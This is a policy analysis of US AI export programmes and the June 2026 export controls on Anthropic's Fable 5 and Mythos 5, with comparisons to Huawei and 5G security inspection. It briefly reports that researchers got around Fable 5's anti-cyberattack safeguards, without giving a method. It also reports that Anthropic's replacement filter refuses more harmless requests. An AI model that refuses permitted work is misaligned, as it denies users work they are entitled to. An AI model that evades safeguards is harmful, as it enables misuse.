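The exports programme fixes the 5G campaign's most obvious weakness, that the United States had no network of its own to sell. It does less to address financing and gives allied companies a smaller share of the business.

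| | 5G campaign | Diffusion rule | Exports programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| American product | None | Chips, in limited amounts | Full packages |
| Money | Some development loans | None | Referrals to federal lenders |
| Allied firms | Main suppliers | Could build freely in 18 places | Mostly data, security and applications |
| Exclusivity | No Huawei or ZTE | Larger chip orders for companies that cut Chinese ties | No Chinese companies in the package |
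| Predictability | Three rounds of chip controls in 15 months | Published limits, never enforced | Published criteria, case-by-case decisions |

Huawei's customers often got a loan from a Chinese state bank along with the equipment. A buyer of an American AI package gets an introduction to a federal lender, which applies its own rules and may refuse the loan. This matters little to the Gulf states, which can pay without loans. Poorer countries still face the price gap that led many of them to choose Huawei, and free Chinese models widen it.

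Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung gained business when governments excluded Huawei, so their home countries had an economic reason to support the campaign. The 51 percent rules, by contrast, reserve most of the value in AI packages for American companies. Foreign firms can still earn money from applications and local installation, which may matter most to a hospital or school. But a French or South Korean minister would find it harder to describe the programme as a joint effort of democracies. Krejsa and colleagues complained that American diplomats sounded like salespeople during the 5G dispute, and selling is now officially part of American diplomats' job.

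The programme requires less exclusivity than the 5G campaign did. Its rules bar Chinese companies from the package but do not require the buyer to give up Chinese AI elsewhere. A government could buy an American package for its tax office and run DeepSeek in its schools. That makes the packages easier for swing states to accept. Washington can ask for more exclusivity in separate agreements, as it did with G42.

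Buyers still have trouble predicting the rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security released its new rule on 15 November 2026, one day before the Commerce Department named the 33 packages. The licence requirement for the five countries took effect on publication, and the public had 60 days to comment afterwards. The rule also requires data centres that already supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies to get a licence within 90 days or face future restrictions. It exempts the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use. Malaysia is one of the five countries despite introducing re-export permits in 2025, and its data centres have large Chinese customers, so it faces both requirements.

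Companies headquartered in the United States do not need the new licences if they report what they ship. A Malaysian company therefore needs permission to buy chips that Microsoft can install in Malaysia without it. The deal with Qatar also favours American companies. It allows up to 300,000 chips through 2028 and reserves 200,000 of them for data centres that American companies operate, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026). Favouring American operators reduces smuggling, because they are easier to supervise, but it also makes the host country more dependent on American companies than if it owned the chips.

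The bureau's rule lists penalties, including import restrictions and tighter licensing, for countries that tolerate evasion. These penalties are more credible than Pompeo's threat to share less intelligence with Britain, because the United States could carry out most of them without losing anything it needs from the other country.

### Would the deals have happened anyway?

The main dispute about the programme is whether it changes what foreign buyers do. Winter-Levy and Tawil think it should be a tool of economic statecraft but risks merely approving deals that industry would pursue without it. Salesforce illustrates this risk. It already has government customers in more than 30 countries and knows how to find more, so an official recommendation may only speed up a sale it would have made anyway.

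The call for proposals partly accounts for this by favoring proposals in which American involvement could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. But this is only a preference. The department can approve a package for any foreign market, does not rank proposals against each other, and has set no limit on the number of packages. Nearly half of applicants got through in the first round.

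The Commerce Department defends the programme by saying that its goal is wide adoption, even among buyers who would have chosen American AI anyway. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick says in *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026) that promoting full American packages strengthens national security and deepens ties with allies. William Kimmitt, the under secretary in charge of the programme, argues in *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026) that American leadership in AI "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies". The 5G record gives this some support, because Huawei's early sales made its later ones easier. Even an ordinary AI sale today could therefore shape what a country buys in ten years.

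That argument is incomplete because government help takes staff time. Officials can prepare only so many meetings and review only so many licences, and they were already short of staff in July. Helping with a sale that would have happened anyway leaves them less time for undecided countries. Giving 33 consortia priority in licence reviews also makes other exporters wait longer, unless the department hires more people.

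The on-demand phase could make the problem better or worse. A consortium that applies with a specific deal has already found a buyer, so many of these deals would presumably go ahead anyway. But officials can ask whether a Chinese company has made a competing offer and what the American bid lacks, which they can't do with a standing package. In Egypt, the Chinese offer was known and the State Department had to put together a rival bid in a hurry. If the department gave priority to such cases, it would meet much of Winter-Levy and Tawil's objection without changing the programme's rules.

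## Dependence on a supplier's government

A country that buys an American AI package has to trust the American government as well as the companies that supply it. The United States spent years warning allies that relying on Huawei meant relying on the Chinese government. It gave them a reason to apply the same warning to American AI in June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two new models from Anthropic, an American AI company, and Anthropic shut the models off worldwide for almost three weeks.

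### The argument against Huawei

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The Chinese government can make Huawei do what it wants.
2. Huawei keeps access to its equipment after the sale, because it supplies the updates and often the maintenance.
3. The Chinese government could therefore use Huawei to spy on a foreign network or shut it down.

Western officials usually supported the first premise with China's National Intelligence Law of 2017. Article 7 requires organisations and citizens to assist state intelligence work and to keep secret what they know about it. Huawei answered with a Chinese law firm's opinion that no law obliges it to put back doors (hidden means of access) in its equipment. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, said he would refuse any request to spy, and in 2019 its chairman offered to sign "no-spy" agreements with foreign governments. These assurances are weak because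 they depend on a Chinese company being able to defy its government and defend the refusal in court, and there is no well-known case of one doing so in an intelligence matter.

Huawei's argument about evidence was stronger, because no government has published proof that the company deliberately built a back door for the Chinese state. In February 2020 American officials told the Wall Street Journal that Huawei could secretly use the access points that networks provide for police wiretaps, but they did not release their intelligence, and Huawei denied the claim. Bloomberg reported in 2019 that Vodafone had found back doors in Huawei equipment in Italy years earlier, but Vodafone said these were diagnostic functions Huawei had failed to remove after development.

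The lack of proof does not refute the argument, but neither premise shows how likely a government is to use such a power, which a buyer also has to judge.

The argument applies equally to suppliers from other countries. An American company must obey American law, and the CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities with a warrant demand data that the company stores abroad. A supplier keeps control of a model that customers use over the internet, but largely loses it once the buyer has the weights. A German company that uses a model on the servers of France's Mistral depends on the French government in the same way, though it is probably less worried about that.

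### The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic was already on bad terms with the Trump administration. It had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted organisations could use it for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report.

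On Friday 12 June, officials asked Anthropic to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes, according to a source close to the company cited in Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Later that day, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to have a licence to provide either model to anyone outside the United States, or to any foreign national inside the country, including its own foreign employees.

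The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality at login, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Two weeks of talks followed. On 26 June the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, after an absence of about 19 days. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*, reports that Lutnick no longer required a licence. In return, Anthropic had promised to watch for security problems itself, tell officials about malicious use and work on standards for later models.

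### Washington's reasons and Anthropic's account

Lutnick wrote in his letter that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of the models. An administration official gave Axios' *Scoop* (2026) a more immediate reason, which was that another company had told the government it could get around the safeguards. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, telling Fox Business that the company had brushed off the government's concerns and could have avoided the controls by taking those concerns seriously. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything.

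Two of these explanations are related, since weak safeguards would make the model more useful to a foreign military. The third should worry foreign customers more, because they can study a model's safeguards before they buy but can't predict the outcome of a phone call between its maker and the White House.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order, that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It called the reported weakness narrow and said other public models could find the same software flaws. In a second account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it said it had tested this claim on several less capable models, including a Chinese one. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also refuses more harmless requests.

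Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in playing down the problem, but about 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. *The Anthropic episode*, an opinion article by the Grenoble law professor Christakis, cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading. But officials told Fox Business that the bypass opened up the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5. The quick settlement doesn't show who was right, since the government might have lifted the controls because the new filter solved a serious problem or because the problem had been small.

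The legal basis was also uncertain. An expert quoted by Reuters said the department had never used the power Lutnick relied on, which covers emerging technologies under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Other experts doubted that the law applied, because people use these models over the internet and nothing crosses a border. The department often sends private letters that require a licence for particular sales of chips or chip-making equipment to China. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls this directive's breadth unprecedented.

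In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other departments had not formally reviewed the letter and did not need to. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

### What allied politicians said

European politicians soon began talking about a "kill switch", meaning Washington's ability to turn off American technology abroad. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, said that a nation dependent on others for its technology could be "unplugged overnight" (Nolan, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, 2026). Politicians who agreed on little else joined in, including Gabriel Attal, the candidate of President Macron's party, and the Dutch politician Geert Wilders, both mentioned in AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s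 Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (2026). A former American official told the New York Times it was "absurd" to let China buy advanced AI chips while barring Canadians from a leading model.

Some of the reaction was exaggerated. Bracy reports in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals had been piloting Fable 5. But the model had been public for only three days, so few hospitals can have come to rely on it.

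The European Commission was more restrained. It said such controls "should not be discriminatory" (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). Its digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, called Europe an economic opportunity, not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU calls for cooperation on frontier AI*).

Within a week, on 18 June, South Korea's science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said that because the United States was restricting Anthropic's model, "our own technological capabilities are more important than ever", according to Bloomingbit. A technology chief at HyperAccel, quoted in The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Scrambles Over 'Mythos' Export Controls... Sovereign AI Gains Momentum*, had expected something of the kind because some Chinese models already restricted foreign use.

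### What allied governments and customers did

Many of the programmes that people now describe as answers to the shutdown began before it.

| Measure | Date | Link to the June controls |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea chooses five teams to build national models | August 2025 | None, ten months earlier |
| Japan plans support for a domestic model | September 2025 | None, nine months earlier |
| European Technological Sovereignty Package | 3 June 2026 | None, nine days earlier |
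| EU talks with the White House on access | June 2026 | Direct response |
| South Korea proposes 4.7 trillion won for a frontier model | September 2026 | Officials had cited the controls when calling for one |

The EU's first step was to ask Washington for access. The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) reports that the controls had cut off even ENISA, the EU's own cybersecurity agency. Europe had little choice in the short term, since Mistral is its only company near the frontier.

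The Commission's sovereignty package consists mainly of proposed laws on chips, cloud computing and AI. The Commission foresees €422 billion of investment over a decade and aims to triple data centre capacity within five to seven years. According to Nolan, it has not settled who will pay. Only about 10 percent of public cloud contracts would carry a strong requirement for European control, and suppliers from anywhere could bid for the rest. The shutdown may help the package through the legislature, but it can't be the reason the Commission proposed the package.

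The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, did respond directly in *Dependence Day?* (2026), published three days after the order. It recommended European preference in public procurement and reserving part of Europe's public computing power for frontier research, but the recommendations came with no funding.

South Korea has the best-documented link between the controls and public spending. In early July, officials were discussing a much larger project to match Mythos. Kim and Han (2026), in *Government*, report that people in government saw the blocking of the model as proof that AI sovereignty mattered. They wanted to stop spreading support across several companies and concentrate it. At the end of August, the country's new AI policy chief, Ha Jung-woo, warned that such controls could return at any time and cited the June case as a reason to keep building frontier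 models at home (The Korea Times, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*, 2026).

Eight days later, officials said the science ministry planned to invest 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) in a model to match the world's best. The Korea Herald reports that Bae wanted to prevent the country from becoming "subordinate to other nations". According to Joo (2026), the money would come through a new fund that the government planned to fill with excess tax revenue from the chip industry. *‘We will invest 21.3 trillion won’* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Lee Jae Myung confirmed the figure in November, alongside 21.3 trillion won for AI, chips and data centres. The National Assembly passed the budget and established the fund on 2 December. But the government can still change up to 20 percent of the fund's spending without parliament's approval (The Korea Times, *National Assembly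 passes record 825 trillion won budget for 2027*, 2026), so the model project could gain or lose money.

South Korea would probably have spent more on domestic models even without the controls. *Gov't bets big on AI, chips for 2027 budget* (Jun, 2026) reports that the government justified its AI budget by citing slow growth and technological competition. A boom in chip sales had given it the money. But the controls strengthened the case for concentrating on a frontier model instead of specialised industrial ones. Even Ha wanted to review whether the existing programme could close the gap with the leaders.

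Japan is a useful comparison because it has a similar policy without the same documented link. Its 2025 plan was already an attempt to avoid relying on American and Chinese AI, according to *Japan to develop domestic AI model with government support* (The Japan News, 2025). The government has since begun testing domestic models against Claude and an Amazon model, citing better handling of Japanese language and culture and steadier demand for local companies (eWeek, *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova*). India had likewise begun funding its own models well before June, and it had joined Pax Silica in February.

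There is more evidence of advice to private customers than of action by them. The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to identify every product that could call a frontier model, switch any that used restricted models to other models, and record the replacements. A partner at another law firm, Baker McKenzie, recommended that companies plan for losing a model as they would for other disruptions. A company could follow this advice and stay with American suppliers by switching from Fable 5 to an older Claude model or an OpenAI model.

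### Was it a kill switch?

Christakis argues that the controls covered only foreigners because of the legal powers available, not because Washington was targeting Europe or any other ally. The government first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans. When that failed, it used export controls, the strongest power it could apply immediately. Export law places few limits on what Americans do at home. The president's emergency economic powers require a declared emergency and a largely foreign threat, while the Defense Production Act is better suited to ordering production than to stopping it. In the 1990s, Washington likewise restricted exports of strong encryption but let Americans use it freely.

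The French council instead interprets the order as a deliberate move against non-Americans and an extension of the effort to contain China. Christakis has the better evidence about the original purpose, since the models became unavailable in California as well as in Paris. But the nationality rule mattered once access began to return. American organisations got Mythos 5 back on 26 June, while Anthropic was still negotiating on behalf of its foreign partners four days later.

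Even if Christakis is right, allies have reason to worry. If the fastest legal tool for stopping a worrying model applies only to foreigners, foreigners will tend to lose access first, whatever Washington thinks of their governments. The American warnings about Huawei mostly concerned a hostile act, probably in a crisis, but the June case arose only from a dispute between a company and its own government.

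### How far the parallel with Huawei goes

The American legal system offers protections that China's does not. Anthropic published its objections within hours and could also have sued, and members of Congress questioned the responsible official in public five weeks later. Huawei could hardly expect any of this if it received a secret order from Beijing.

These protections work slowly, though, and mostly serve the company. Anthropic complied on the day it received the letter, and the government did not publish the order. A hospital in Lyon using the model would have learned of the order when the model stopped working. American companies formally pass the judicial-review test in Poland's 2019 declaration on 5G because a court can overturn an order like Lutnick's, but no judge reviewed this one before it took effect.

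Customers could also replace Fable 5 far more easily than an operator can replace a radio network. If the best model is worth 10 percent more to a company than the next best, a company that goes without it for 19 days loses about half a percent of a year's value and has the trouble of switching twice. Cyber defenders lose more, since Mythos 5 was unusually good at finding flaws before attackers did.

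Most of the close substitutes were also American, so Washington could restrict them in the same way. Switching between American companies protects a customer against a dispute like Anthropic's, but offers little protection if the customer's own country has a dispute with the United States. In that case, the customer needs a domestic model or one it has downloaded, and many of the best downloadable models are Chinese. The June controls therefore helped the competitors that the American export programme is meant to keep out.

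The warnings about Huawei concerned the lasting loss of a supplier, and an interruption of 19 days is minor by comparison. The French council thinks a large or long shutdown of ordinary digital services is unlikely, but it cites a smaller case that has lasted. Nicolas Guillou, a French judge at the International Criminal Court, has had no access to American digital services since the United States sanctioned him in 2025.

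The US government can still restrict access now that the interruption has ended. Kessler told Congress that AI companies now know his agency has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". He was warning American developers, but their foreign customers would lose access again if he acted on the warning.

### What assurance would buyers believe?

A supplier's promise to keep serving foreign customers offers them little protection if its government can order it to stop. Anthropic wanted to keep serving its foreign customers and could not, and Huawei could not credibly promise to disobey Beijing. Hosting the system in the customer's country doesn't solve the problem either. The French council points out that hosting data and computing in France would not stop an American provider from switching off its service there, though it might help in negotiations with Washington.

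The buyer could instead ask for a trusted third party to hold a copy of the weights and release it if the supply stops. This would be a strong assurance because it would not depend on anyone's goodwill at the time. However, it would also undermine a justified shutdown. If Fable 5 had really been dangerous, a copy in Paris would have kept it running after the US government and Anthropic had both decided to withdraw it. American officials would be unlikely to accept that for their most capable models.

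A narrower promise might be easier to keep. In June the older Claude models stayed online, so customers lost only the newest one. The United States could guarantee the same in future by exempting allied customers from sudden controls on any model in general use for, say, a year. It could still stop a new model quickly, and allies could safely build important services on the older ones. A buyer could also keep a downloaded model as a backup and switch to it for a day every few months to check that its services still worked.

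Any such commitment would be more believable in a published rule than in an official's statement. A rule could name the grounds for cutting off allies, require notice except in an emergency and set a date when a control lapses unless the government renews it. Washington could still break or repeal the rule, as it did with the AI diffusion rule, but it would have to do so openly. Anthropic has asked for a transparent process set out in law, and Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on Kessler's committee, complained that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to single companies. Kessler said he expected more rules on the release of frontier models. He also told the committee he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

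## How telecom security requirements were inspected and enforced

Buyers who doubt a supplier's promises can ask for assurance, meaning evidence from inspection or testing that a product meets a stated requirement. The mobile industry set up a certification scheme for equipment from any manufacturer, and European governments agreed on criteria for judging the suppliers themselves. Britain examined Huawei's products most closely, through a special centre that inspected the company's source code and found serious faults. Yet years of bad results did less to stop operators from buying Huawei equipment than the prospect that inspectors could no longer examine it properly.

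### A security centre on Huawei's payroll

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury in November 2010. Huawei paid for it and employed its staff, who needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. They looked for weaknesses in the hardware and software that Huawei sold to British operators, then sent their findings to the government, the operators and Huawei.

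Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had assumed that GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, ran the centre, and objected when it learned that Huawei did. Its June 2013 report, *Foreign Investment in the Critical National Infrastructure*, called this a "self-policing arrangement" and recommended that GCHQ employ the centre's staff.

The UK government let Huawei employees continue to staff the centre that evaluated the security of the company's equipment. In the UK Government's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), the National Security Adviser, Kim Darroch, argued that only Huawei employees could have full access to the company's code and engineers, partly because Huawei had confidentiality agreements with hundreds of suppliers. The government created an Oversight Board for the centre, with a GCHQ official as chair and a Huawei executive as deputy. GCHQ took charge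 of senior appointments, and the accounting firm Ernst & Young checked every year that Huawei's headquarters was not interfering in the centre's work.

The committee's concern was reasonable, but the staff do not seem to have been lenient with their employer. They reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems in 2018, and significantly more in 2019. They might still have missed a carefully hidden back door. GCHQ had told the committee that the equipment contained over a million lines of code, and that nobody could check that much code and be sure of finding everything.

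### Why the inspectors could not match the code to the network

The centre's staff read source code, the version of a program that engineers write. Networks run binaries, which software tools produce from that code. To confirm that Huawei's released binary matched the source code, the centre had to build its own binary from the code and compare the two. Small differences were acceptable if someone could explain them.

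The centre first tried this in 2011 and failed, because Huawei's headquarters had sent it only part of the source code. After Huawei finished sending the complete code in 2017, the build tools became the obstacle, because some of them could produce different binaries from the same source code. The computers that ran them also contained leftovers from earlier work, and the centre could not recreate many of these set-ups in Banbury.

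By mid-2018 the centre could reliably reproduce only one product, a piece of broadband equipment. No British operator could install the version it reproduced, because that version depended on other software that their networks did not have. Multiple software versions also made the work harder. In 2019 the centre had to examine five versions of Huawei's 5G base-station software for just four operators.

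Without confirming that the source code they reviewed matched the software on a network, inspectors could approve harmless code while the network ran something else. A match would have shown only that they had read the right code, not that the software was secure. The NCSC, the cyber agency within GCHQ, blamed the defects it found on poor engineering and did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them, but an attacker can exploit an accidental weakness as easily as a deliberate one.

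### Four annual reports

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) was the first in which the board lowered its confidence, saying it could now give "only limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently reduced the risks to national security. One reason was the failure to match code. Another was that Huawei's products contained software whose makers would stop supporting it before the products reached the end of their lives.

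The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019) gives the most detail. In one version of Huawei's 4G base-station software, inspectors found 70 complete copies of four different versions of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and 304 partial copies. Fixing a flaw in OpenSSL would have meant finding and correcting every affected copy. A later version of Huawei's software had only six complete copies, but it still appeared to contain ten publicly known flaws, some dating from 2006.

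Inspectors also found code that gave an unsafe function the name of a safe one. A reviewer who searched for the unsafe function would miss it, and the board thought some developers might be "actively working to hide bad coding practice rather than fix it". Huawei promised to spend $2 billion over five years on improving its engineering, but the NCSC thought the company had set a budget without a plan for the work.

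Each report covers the previous calendar year. The last two rows come from the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020* and *Annual Report 2021*.

| Report | Products evaluated | Matching source code to binaries | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 27 | One product, not yet in use | Limited assurance |
| 2019 | 39 | Four products supplied, checks unfinished | Limited assurance, no material progress |
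| 2020 | 42 | Eight builds verified | Limited assurance, limited progress |
| 2021 | 24 | Eight builds met expectations | Specific faults fixed, no overall improvement |

Huawei responded to pressure on specific problems. By the end of 2020, Huawei and the operators had updated or replaced about half of the circuit boards that ran an outdated operating system, and another 23 percent had reached the end of their supported life. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had no evidence that Huawei was changing how it developed software for the rest of the world. Huawei also still treated matching the inspected source code to the installed software as a special project for Britain, though a well-run company could do it routinely.

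Public reporting on the centre's work then stopped. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* cites a Telegraph article saying that Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, had decided to shelve the next report, although the centre was still operating.

### The industry's own certificate

The Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme (NESAS), created by the operators' trade association, the GSMA, was the mobile industry's alternative to separate national inspections. Most of the tests come from 3GPP, the body that writes the technical standards for mobile networks. According to the GSMA's *Network Equipment Security Assurance Scheme* (2025), one aim was to avoid a patchwork of national requirements.

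A manufacturer goes through four steps:

1. It checks its own methods for developing and updating products against the scheme's requirements, and declares that it meets them.
2. Outside auditors examine those methods.
3. It submits a product to a laboratory, with a written declaration that it used the audited methods to build it.
4. The laboratory checks the evidence for that declaration and tests the product.

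3GPP's Security Assurance Specifications set requirements and tests for each type of equipment. A laboratory might check whether a product still accepts a default password, leaves unnecessary connections open or crashes when it receives a malformed message. British inspectors found faults of this kind in Huawei's products, so the tests are worth running. However, the tests probably would not have revealed Huawei's disorderly process for turning source code into binaries.

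Manufacturers have a lot of control over the process. They choose the auditor (GSMA, *Network Security Assurance Scheme*, 2023) and can pick any authorised laboratory (GSMA website). Slides by Leadbeater (2023) describe the scheme as "funded by industry". The laboratory gives its report to the manufacturer, which decides whether to show it to customers, as Converge Digest reported when the scheme was new. An auditor that wants more business has some reason to be lenient. Laboratories must hold an international accreditation, which limits this problem but does not remove it.

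Huawei's 5G equipment passed the NESAS security assessment, according to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site. Nokia and Ericsson passed too, according to VanillaPlus' *NESAS*. A certificate that all the leading suppliers hold does not help an operator choose between them, though it may have pushed them all to improve.

The NCSC's guidance for operators, *Vendor Security Assessment*, said that the "private, paper-based assessments" under NESAS were unlikely to provide useful evidence about a product's security. The NCSC wanted evidence that covered the exact hardware and code customers were buying and that customers could recheck themselves. This criticism applies better to the NESAS audits than to the laboratory tests. The GSMA itself describes NESAS only as a "common baseline" to which operators and national agencies can add.

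A pass therefore means that one version of a product did well in a set of known tests, and that its manufacturer had sound written procedures and some evidence of following them. It does not show that an operator is running that version, that the next update will be as good, or that the manufacturer would refuse an order from its government.

### Judging the supplier instead of the product

In May 2019 the Czech government invited officials from more than 30 countries, the EU and NATO to Prague to discuss 5G security. The chair's closing statement, the Prague Proposals, recommended that governments consider whether a foreign state could influence a supplier, including how that state is governed and whether it has signed agreements on cybersecurity or data protection. It also recommended transparency about who owns suppliers. The statement named no company or country and had no legal force.

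The EU toolbox of 2020 uses similar criteria. They come from a joint risk assessment that member states had completed the previous October, which asks about:

- links between the supplier and a government outside the EU
- that country's laws, especially if it lacks democratic checks or has no security or data protection agreement with the EU
- who owns the supplier
- that government's ability to put pressure on the supplier, including through the location of its factories
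- the quality of its products and its ability to keep supplying them

Officials can answer most of these questions from laws, company records and intelligence, without inspecting any products. The assessment is therefore cheap, though operators may face large costs if a supplier fails it.

A government learns little about the quality of a vendor's equipment from political criteria such as the vendor's ownership and the laws it is subject to. Ericsson easily meets these criteria, but in December 2018 an expired certificate in its software cut off mobile data for millions of customers of the British operator O2 for most of a day.

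### A country ban in disguise?

Critics say these criteria only appear neutral. Huawei could fix every fault the British inspectors found and still fail to meet the criteria, because it cannot change China's laws or system of government. Governments have also applied the criteria selectively. Ericsson and Nokia have factories in China, which the EU's question about factory locations should cover, but European governments have focused on Huawei and ZTE.

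The main objection to relying on product tests is that they cannot show what a supplier will do later if its government gives it an order. Inspectors can only examine code that already exists, and a manufacturer can change it with the next update. *The Telecommunications Security Bill 2020* (2020), the UK government's assessment of the planned law's effects, concluded that technical measures could largely manage the cybersecurity risks. It made an exception for the danger of the whole country depending on a high-risk vendor, which it said required giving ministers powers to limit that vendor's role.

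The reply is right about what tests can do, but it also supports part of the criticism, because a test of whether a government can compel its companies will inevitably be largely a test of countries. Such a test is still fair if the country really is the source of the risk. Ericsson's and Nokia's Chinese factories create some risk, but much less than Huawei's position does, because Beijing could disrupt production there but would not control the updates that come from Sweden or Finland.

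The accusation that security requirements disguise other motives is more convincing when a government won't explain its decision. A manufacturer that disagrees with a laboratory result can ask for another test, but it has little way to challenge a secret judgement about its home government. Governments could answer much of this criticism by publishing their reasons and assessing every supplier, including those from friendly countries.

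### Access after the sale

Inspections soon go out of date because manufacturers keep changing their software. In 2019 the British centre found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment. Huawei fixed them on time, but the fix added a command that could switch off other protections. Anyone who inspected the equipment only before purchase would have missed the fault in the repair, and would also have missed the original flaws if an update had introduced them.

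The centre's continued access to equipment and testing tools depended on Huawei and, after 2019, on the US government. When the United States put Huawei's British company on its Entity List, the listing also covered the centre and delayed some of its testing tools and equipment. Huawei moved the centre to a new company in November 2020 to avoid this. That year Huawei was also late in delivering six of the nine pieces of hardware the centre requested, although the board said the delays did no harm. The board was more worried about a contractual matter that had in practice limited the NCSC's freedom to choose which products the centre examined.

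Redesigned products were a bigger problem. Huawei began replacing American components in 2019, and the board warned that the extra work of checking new hardware might limit how many products Britain could use. The American chip rule of May 2020 raised further doubts about inspection, and in July the NCSC advised operators to stop buying certain Huawei products.

The poor inspection results had probably contributed to the limits Britain imposed on Huawei in January 2020, since the NCSC cited the company's weak engineering among its reasons for treating it as high-risk. But the results had not led to a ban. The NCSC could tolerate faults it knew about because it could tell operators how to protect themselves and, if necessary, tell Huawei what to repair.

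### Who could punish a failure?

For its first decade, no penalties backed the British centre's work. Operators did not have to use it, and by 2013 only three of the five that bought from Huawei did. An operator later installed a Huawei text-messaging system despite problems with its evaluation. The operator was supposed to move to a version that the centre could examine, but had not done so by July 2018. The government had some powers under a 1984 law, but the Cabinet Office thought that using them would probably lead to a court challenge and that the government would have to compensate the operator.

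| | British inspection | NESAS | Supplier criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it could detect | Coding faults, outdated components, unreliable builds | Known weaknesses, poor procedures | Exposure to a foreign government's orders |
| Who paid | Huawei | Manufacturers | Governments for the assessment, mostly operators for replacement |
| Who could impose a penalty | Nobody in practice before 2021 | Nobody, unless a buyer or regulator required a pass | Governments that had put the criteria into law |
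| Effect on purchases | Probably contributed to the limits of January 2020 | No clear effect on decisions about Huawei | Bans or limits in some countries |

The EU toolbox was also voluntary, and member states applied it unevenly. In Japan, operators followed even a mildly worded supply-chain clause because the ministry could refuse them the frequencies they needed. Governments determined to restrict a supplier are also more likely to create penalties, so penalties alone may not explain the difference. But penalties still matter to an operator that would save money by ignoring a requirement.

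Britain's Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 places legal security duties on operators and lets the regulator, Ofcom, fine them up to 10 percent of turnover for breaching those duties. The UK Government's *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* explains that Ofcom also monitors compliance and can demand information from operators. Ministers can separately restrict a high-risk vendor's equipment, as they did with Huawei.

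The security duties fall on operators, not manufacturers. Ofcom can take action against an operator with British customers, but it may be unable to do so against a manufacturer in China or Sweden. The risk of a fine gives operators a reason to demand better evidence from suppliers before signing a contract, and to insist on access to the suppliers' products for as long as the products are in use.

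## Safety conditions on exported AI systems

By late 2026 most American conditions on AI exports concerned who held the chips, where they were and how well data centres guarded them, and few concerned what a model would help its users do. American developers handled that themselves, by training models to refuse some requests and watching for misuse on their own servers, and the European Union had started to regulate it from the buyer's side. A condition has little effect unless it still applies after export, someone can check it, and breaking it has consequences. All three depend heavily on how the buyer receives the system.

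### Where the safeguards are

A developer can build safeguards into the weights by training the model to refuse dangerous requests or leaving dangerous material out of the training data. It can also add safeguards to the service around the model, such as classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests and answers), monitoring for misuse and checks on who opens an account. Guards, vetted staff and cybersecurity at the data centre protect chips and weights from theft. The developer's staff test models before release and respond to incidents afterwards.

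These safeguards survive export to different degrees:

| Safeguard | Chips sold to a foreign owner | American-run data centre abroad | Access over the internet | Weights handed over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the weights | None supplied | Yes, in American models | Yes | Yes, until someone retrains the model |
| In the service | None supplied | Yes, for models the operator offers | Yes | Only if the new holder adds them |
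| In the data centre | Only if a licence requires them | Yes | Yes, at the provider's site | Only if a contract requires them |
| In the developer's organisation | None supplied | Yes, for models it still supports | Yes | Testing before release, but no way to repair copies |

An American company that only rents out chips abroad has less control than the second column suggests. It can check who its customers are, but it may not see which models they run or what they use those models for.

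The means of checking and punishing vary just as much:

| Form of delivery | Who can check | Penalty for a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold to a foreign owner | American officials or auditors, if the buyer lets them in | No more chips, and fines for anyone American law can reach |
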